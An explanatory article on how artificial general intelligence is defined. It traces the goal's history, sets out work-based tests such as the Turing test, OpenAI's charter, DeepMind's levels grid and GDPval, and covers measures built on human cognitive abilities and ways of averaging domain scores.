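# Artificial general intelligence as a concept: what the goal means, human-based and non-human designs, and why it is hard to define

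## The goal and the words for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine, still hypothetical on most accounts, with broad and flexible intelligence that could take on unfamiliar problems in many fields. An ordinary AI program handles only the tasks its makers prepared it for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and several of its rivals name AGI as their goal. Researchers disagree about what the machine would have to do, and some say it already exists. The goal dates from the start of AI as a field in the 1950s. The term AGI came some forty years later and caught on among people who thought most of their colleagues had given up on the goal.

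### What the founders wanted

In August 1955 four American researchers proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying "artificial intelligence". The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the phrase is generally credited to John McCarthy, one of the four. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves, but they listed no particular job for machines to do. They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than computing power, and they expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one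 summer.

Confident forecasts followed the 1956 workshop. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins with a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field. Simon expected the problems that machines could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He also said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997. Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most writers date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960.

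Simon's forecast seems milder in context. He added that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as work on rough ground or face to face with customers. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant a machine of fully human ability. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. So the context softens Simon's prediction about employment more than his claim about what machines would be able to do.

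Not everyone in the field shared his confidence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. Some of the legend is also unreliable. *Life* magazine in 1970 had Minsky promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied ever having said it, yet the passage still circulates as his, for instance in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

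By then the work was going badly. Some early researchers had believed that chess contained the principles of all intelligent behaviour, so that a program that mastered it would lead to programs that could do everything else. Their methods worked on carefully simplified problems but failed on larger ones. After a 1966 advisory report found no usable machine translation of scientific text and no prospect of any, the American government stopped funding translation research. The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities on the basis of the 1973 Lighthill report.

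Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which had a more modest aim. An expert system reproduces a specialist's decisions on one narrow matter, usually from a large set of hand-written rules. One called R1, which configured orders for new computers, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the result as a major shift of emphasis, from programs with people's general problem-solving abilities to "performance programs" competent in one speciality. He expected the field to turn back towards the general aim, with the specialised programs serving as tools for the general ones.

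### A new name for an old aim

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was writing about arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) and needed a term for machines that could run a war economy without people. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. They could be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and they did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people.

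AI researchers did not notice the term, and it was later invented again. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title was *Real AI*, which they knew would annoy people. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he e-mailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. An AGI conference followed in 2008 and became a regular event. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title, and they first met at the 2010 conference.

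Goertzel liked that the term "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the statistical factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also acknowledged that the term had weak points, since no real system will ever be completely general and nobody has a wholly clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg later proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence.

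Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" was an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games. She points out that some of the narrow work, including work on games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Bryson has a good case, since the narrowness of a problem is a poor guide to how widely the resulting method will apply.

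### Neighbouring terms

A narrow AI is a system competent only at the tasks its developers built or trained it to do. The standard example is Deep Blue, which beat the best chess player in the world but could not play cards.

Human-level AI means AI that matches people, but the term is vague unless it specifies which people and which tasks. A machine that matched the average adult at everything could not read a heart scan or draft a merger agreement, while one that matched the best specialist in every field would be more capable than any person who has ever lived. The choice of tasks matters as much. Mitchell observes that as robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, the common definitions of AGI narrowed to exclude physical tasks and cover only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

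Many writers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but "general" refers to the breadth of a machine's abilities and "human-level" to a standard of comparison. A machine could conceivably be very general without resembling any human profile of strengths. Goertzel (2007) described AGI in practice as a system able to reflect on itself and to learn and adapt creatively, without mentioning human scores.

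Superintelligence means an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every domain. Transformative AI is instead defined by its consequences, as AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A collection of narrow systems could in principle do that without any AGI. An AGI that cost more to run than the people it might replace could change relatively little for a while.

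"Strong AI" causes the most confusion. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, but the philosopher John Searle had already used it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Searle introduced the phrase to attack that thesis. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those that come in. People outside get sensible answers, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either.

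Philosophers still argue over whether Searle was right, but his argument doesn't count against AGI. He grants that the room's answers are good, and calling a machine an AGI is a claim about its answers. Gubrud made the same distinction when he said that his machines need not be conscious. Someone can therefore believe without contradiction that AGI is close and that no computer will ever have a mind.

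### Breadth and skill

Most of the current debate about AGI is about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run it through the network. At each point, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. After a great many repetitions, the network predicts text well. To make it write, software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

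Developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions followed well, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. They also connect it to tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Nobody has to write a separate module for translation or cooking, because the training text contains translations, recipes, proofs and quarrels, and a network that predicts all of it well has to learn some skill at each.

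That breadth makes it necessary to distinguish generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance level, how well it does a given task. The word "intelligence" covers both. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human but can do only arithmetic, so it has superhuman performance and almost no generality. By contrast, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would attempt summaries, translations and quiz questions without special training for any of them, but it did most of these tasks badly.

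Progress on one dimension need not bring progress on the other. For example, a faster calculator is no more general than a slow one. *AGI Progress Report*, a newsletter piece from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, tempers enthusiasm about language models by comparing them to calculators. It says that some of their abilities were superhuman, as a calculator's are, but that people could learn many things that AI systems of the day were far from being able to learn.

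Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, turned the two dimensions into a grid in 2023. According to Scientific American, they class each system as narrow or general and assign it one of six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. They rated that year's ChatGPT "emerging AGI", meaning that it did as well as or slightly better than an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must manage to count as general. Performance is fairly easy to measure once a task is fixed, but generality still has no agreed unit, which causes much of the difficulty in defining AGI.

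### Past the human level

Few of the pioneers thought that machines would stop at the human level. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker whose forecasts Muehlhauser collects, made the fullest early argument. Designing machines is intellectual work. Good wrote in 1959 that once a machine is good enough at it, people can have it design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and an "explosion" follows. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what writers now mean by superintelligence.

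Good also had a reason to think the range of human intelligence is narrow. In 1962 he suggested that the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Isaac Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. On this view, the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small compared with the work needed to reach the human range, and an engineer who had reached it would have no particular reason to stop within it.

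Gubrud reached a similar conclusion without assuming self-improvement. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would also work without tiring, have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and pass its whole education to a copy in far less than twenty years. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. He expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence.

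Good's dates were badly wrong. He guessed 1978 for the explosion, and by 1970 had moved the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. His argument also works only if each generation of machines gains design ability faster than the next improvement gets harder to find, which he did not show. Gubrud's argument needs only the weaker assumption that machines keep their existing advantages while they acquire the abilities they lack, though a program that needed vast computation for each thought might lose its advantage in speed or cost. If he is right, and AGI is strictly defined as matching people at everything, the first AGI would already be far better than people at many things by the time its weakest ability reached human level.

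This helps explain why ordinary usage doesn't separate the two goals. Goertzel and Pennachin's book covered machines at the human level "and beyond" from the start. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans", and on the DeepMind grid superhuman ability is the top level of AGI. So when someone promises AGI, or warns against it, they may mean a machine as capable as a competent colleague or one that no human could understand.

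Three questions are therefore open. The first is what would count as AGI. It could be doing people's jobs, having their full set of mental abilities, reaching goals in any environment, or learning new skills quickly. Nothing would count if general intelligence is a mistaken idea. The second question is how to build AGI, whether by copying the human brain or mind or by designing a kind of thinking that suits computers. The third is how anyone would know they had succeeded. Mitchell doubts that we can learn much from a machine passing the bar exam, since it may still be unable to do what a lawyer with the same score can do.

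## AGI as the ability to do human work

The most practical definition of AGI is a machine that can do what people do, especially paid work. This definition needs no theory of intelligence, because an employer can tell whether a bookkeeper keeps accurate books without knowing how bookkeepers think, and could check a machine's books in the same way. Researchers also have less room to pick tasks that suit their programs, because employers and clients have already decided which tasks are worth paying for and what standard they will accept. Most people who hope for AGI or fear it are thinking of its effects on jobs, wealth and power, which depend on what the machine can do rather than how it does it.

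### From conversation to employment

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. A human interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing suggested that people who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling only one intelligent. He meant the test to be broad, so the interrogator can ask about almost any subject, including chess and mathematics.

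*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists the standard complaints that the Turing test is too behavioural, too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world. Other critics think it is too easy, because people are quick to see a mind in a simple program, or too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators could spot a weak opponent. In some games, Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa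 to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and didn't know very much.

Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. LLaMa with the persona reached 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa 38%. GPT-4o scored 21%, slightly below ELIZA's 23%.

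GPT-4.5 clearly passed the Turing test, but Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best signs of a real person, so a machine could improve its chances by hiding what it knew. The test does show whether a machine can stand in for a person in a short conversation. Longer games with expert interrogators would be harder to win, but they would still penalise a machine for being better than a person.

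Under the employment test that Nilsson proposed in 2005, a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do, and it isn't penalized for not seeming human. A machine that cleans hotel rooms, for example, doesn't have to pass for a person. Nilsson's lecture slides list housekeeping cleaner as a sample job, along with receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper, so he meant to include physical work.

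*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compares Nilsson's employment test with two others. One is the coffee test, inspired by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. The other is Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. MIRI considers the employment test more demanding than either. It is broader, since a student takes one degree and the labour market contains thousands of jobs. But many specialised programs could do those jobs between them, so the test shows general intelligence only if a single system does them all.

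### OpenAI's charter and the DeepMind grid

The most influential work-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do better than people, not just match them, and work largely without supervision, but it can fail at a large minority of jobs. The charter doesn't specify a test for AGI, which matters more than it would in most mission statements because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also refers to AGI.

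In *Position: Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the grid of performance and generality, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review the charter's definition along with eight others. They like that it ignores how a machine works and offers economic value as a possible measure. But they doubt that this measure captures everything people mean by intelligence, since it reflects emotional intelligence and artistic creativity only indirectly. They also object that a machine has to be in use before it produces economic value. They think a system that can do a job should still count even if the law or public opinion keeps it from doing so.

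The table sets out their own grid, with examples that date mostly from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
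| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in the language, so Level 2 is a much harder standard than Level 1. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" could be superhuman at some of them and poor at a few. Morris and colleagues do not require a system to perform physical tasks, but they do require it to learn new skills and ask for help when needed.

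"Levels of AGI" considers "Competent AGI" the best fit for most earlier definitions, but it places OpenAI's at the "Exceptional" level, which means performing among the top 1% of skilled people. The wording of OpenAI's charter doesn't require that level. A machine that did most jobs slightly better than the typical worker would also "outperform humans", but it would be two levels lower on the grid.

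The grid is much less precise about generality. Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high, though probably not 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid allows only "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees of generality instead (recounted in *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide which tasks to count.

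### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 take their tasks from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, it takes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. This gives 44 occupations, including jobs in health care, manufacturing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment customer. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

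The OpenAI team based its main results on a subset of 220 tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and a human expert, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model exactly as good as the human experts would score somewhat above 50%, still well below GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

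*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result. It collected 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, including product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5, and the projects cost about $144,000 in total. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and the best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, reached 2.5%.

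In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare AI work with professional work, so the gap probably comes more from the tasks than from the scoring. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, delivered as text or office files, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects more often call for 3D models, animation or audio. They are also longer, but length probably matters less than it seems to, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the index doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could transcribe quickly.

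The software around a model, its harness, also affects the result. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems tested on the index had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, now allows up to 24 hours, supplies more than 30 professional applications and has a second AI agent criticise the first one's work. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. These changes in testing account for some of the rise since launch, but probably not most of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer time limit and the extra software and still scored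 only about 4%.

Checking the work takes a lot of effort. One of the freelance projects asks for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Evaluators could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

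A perfect score on either benchmark would not be enough to meet the charter's definition. The tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary files, whereas much of an office job is finding out what somebody wants. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and project management. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that a model performed worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more and spend their time planning and checking, not that employers can replace whole jobs.

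### Which people and which work

"Humans" in the charter could mean the median adult, the typical worker in each job or the best person in the world. The median adult is too low a standard for skilled jobs, while a machine might be able to replace almost all other workers before it could beat the best specialist in most fields. The typical skilled worker makes the most sense for a definition about work, because that is the person an employer could hire instead of using the machine. A machine that met this standard in most occupations would still have a wider range of skills than any individual, since nobody is a competent pharmacist, sound engineer and tax lawyer at once.

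The comparison also depends on what tools people have. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared may use AI. Excluding it would make the comparison artificial once most workers use it every day. But if people can use it, the machine has to outperform a person it is helping, so it could do most of the work in an occupation and still fall short. There is also little agreement about how well humans perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind grid, criticises existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people.

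"Most" work is just as ambiguous. Imagine an economy with ten occupations and 1,000 workers who all work the same hours. A new system outperforms people in seven of the occupations, which employ 600 workers at an average of $40,000 a year. It cannot do the other three, which employ 400 workers at an average of $90,000. Measured by occupations, the system does 70% of the work, and measured by hours it does 60%. Measured by value, it does 40%, because workers in the seven occupations earn $24 million of the economy's $60 million in wages. The system is therefore an AGI by the first two measures but not by the third.

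The benchmarks have the same problem. In the launch results, Manus completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, but these were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. GDPval selects occupations by total wages but gives each one the same number of tasks, so a small occupation affects the score as much as a large one.

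"Economically valuable" suggests weighting work by wages, but wages also reflect licensing rules, bargaining power and scarcity, and they give no weight to unpaid care of children or elderly parents. Hours would be a better guide to how much human activity a machine could take over. If progress is gradual, the date on which a machine passes "most" will depend heavily on which measure people choose. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps.

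Leaving out physical work makes the target much easier to reach. Morris and colleagues leave it out because robots lag behind, and they suspect OpenAI does the same, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But the exclusion fits poorly with a definition based on the economy, and some critics reject it because they think thought cannot be separated from bodily skill. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, making up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. This estimate covers many different robots, so it is not evidence of a general one. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. How close robots come to meeting the definition therefore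 depends heavily on whether "outperform" includes cost.

A harder problem is that automation changes which work is valuable. Suppose that competition from the system in the ten-occupation economy lowers average pay in its seven occupations from $40,000 to $10,000, while everyone keeps working and other wages stay the same. Those occupations now pay $6 million out of $42 million, so the system's share of valuable work has fallen from 40% to 14% without any change in its abilities. By this measure, the system is further from being an AGI because it lowered pay for the work it can do. Automation can also change the jobs themselves. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that new technology often transforms a whole process rather than repeating what people did, so comparing a machine's abilities with people's may not help much in predicting whether it will replace them.

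One remedy is to fix the list of jobs and their wages at a particular date. The Remote Labor Index does roughly this when it tracks the falling cost of completing the same 240 projects. But a fixed list goes out of date, and machines that could do the work of 1800 would not have much general intelligence by today's standards. Mazeika and colleagues illustrate what is missing with the electronic calculator, which took over the job of people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the new jobs they retrained for. They expect that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been tuned to the test, would probably have enough general ability to take on new jobs as they appear. A benchmark of finished projects cannot test this prediction, because the test would require jobs the system had never seen.

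## AGI as the full set of human mental abilities

Some researchers define AGI as a machine with every mental ability of a well-educated adult, regardless of what work it can do. They focus on abilities such as memory and reasoning because people do not acquire these for any particular job and use them to take on jobs that did not exist when they were born. Applying this definition requires a list of human mental abilities and a way to measure each one, and psychologists have worked on both for more than a century.

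### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. A correlation measures this tendency. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, 0 when they show no such relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50. When every correlation in a set of tests is positive, psychologists call the pattern a "positive manifold".

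Factor analysis condenses a table of correlations into a few underlying numbers. Principal component analysis, a closely related method that is easier to follow, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of their variance (their spread across people). Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.45. The best weighted sum is then the average of the standardised scores, and it captures (1 + 9 × 0.45) ÷ 10 of the variance, or about half. If the tests were unrelated, no weighted sum could capture more than a tenth.

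Spearman called the common factor g, for general intelligence. In human samples it usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that the g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that g predicts people's education, job performance and health.

The reason for the correlations is less clear. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. But Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. It would also appear if abilities helped one another to grow, for example if a larger vocabulary made reasoning easier to learn. On these last two accounts, g summarises a person's abilities without causing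 them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence*, the researcher Rogier Kievit says the meaning of g is "still very much up for debate".

Whatever causes it, g describes how individuals within a group differ, not how capable the group is. Researchers have found a general factor in people at all levels of ability and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

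### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

A single factor leaves at least half of the variance in test scores unexplained. Some tests correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict, which suggests that they share a narrower ability. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from knowledge acquired through experience. He and John Horn later expanded this into a longer list of abilities. In 1993, John Carroll surveyed decades of factor analyses and arranged the results in three levels. Kevin McGrew then combined their work into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this model.

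Well before the current debate, *AI Evaluation* (2014) noted that the topics of an AI textbook, such as problem solving, learning, perception and language, roughly match some of the model's broad abilities.

### A score for AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the CHC model into a test for machines. Their co-authors included McGrew, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that makes human labour economically obsolete. They also reject earnings as a measure of AGI, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can bring in billions.

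The test has ten domains worth 10% each, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the domains to the CHC model and finds that they omit six of its 16 broad abilities, which cover senses such as touch and smell, bodily movement and specialised knowledge. The omission of specialised knowledge separates this definition most clearly from those based on work, because a machine could score 100% and still be unable to do a pharmacist's job without training.

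| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
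| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

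These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. GPT-5's scores varied widely between domains, from full marks in mathematics to none in storing new memories. They also varied within domains. In on-the-spot reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which requires a system to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its attempts.

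The score for memory storage is zero because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model retains nothing it reads in a conversation unless the surrounding software keeps a record. Developers work around this with very long context windows (the text a model can take into account at once), which can hold an entire software project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also criticize the use of web search, which can hide how unreliably a model recalls what it learned in training.

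Notes are a better substitute for some kinds of memory than for others. An employer might not care whether a system remembers a client's preferences or looks them up in its notes. Similarly, a person with amnesia can look up a colleague's name in a diary, but reading about last month's violin practice will not improve their playing. So the objection to workarounds is strongest for skills that come with practice.

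Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that people can grade by hand instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders could give the same model different scores. The total also depends heavily on the weights. Planning is worth 1%, while a natural-sounding voice and smooth conversation are together worth 3%. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with using a list of abilities that AI developers cannot rewrite to suit themselves. It objects that the choice of weights and the adaptation of human tests are still discretionary, and that the definition does not make clear whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

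### Adding up an uneven profile

Adding the ten domain scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would score 90%, the same as a system with 90% in every domain. Only the first would have a serious weakness, because it could not remember yesterday's meeting. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

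Another solution is to use a different kind of average. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which penalises low scores even more. The table compares the three averages.

| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
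| 90% in all ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 10% in one | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 100% in nine, 1% in one | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of a model's domain scores. The method raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The method then averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the GPT-5 figure in the table of domains.

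Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. That is plausible, but the new scores depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because it scores zero on memory storage, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces each zero with one-millionth of a full score. A replacement a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% to 8%, even though the model hadn't changed. If GPT-5 scored 30% on memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. A measure this sensitive to small differences near zero needs very precise tests of a system's weakest abilities, because one lucky success in those tests can greatly change the overall score.

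The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scores 60% on auditory processing, but when Fourati takes a geometric mean within that domain, the score falls almost to zero because GPT-5 failed the tests of rhythm, musical judgement and speech sounds. Many people also have a poor sense of rhythm, and a deaf person might score zero on auditory processing. A geometric mean across domains would then give that person zero for general intelligence, which is absurd. Losing the ability to form memories would damage the rest of someone's thinking far more than losing their hearing. No formula that treats all ten domains alike can capture this difference, so a sound method would first have to establish which abilities the others depend on.

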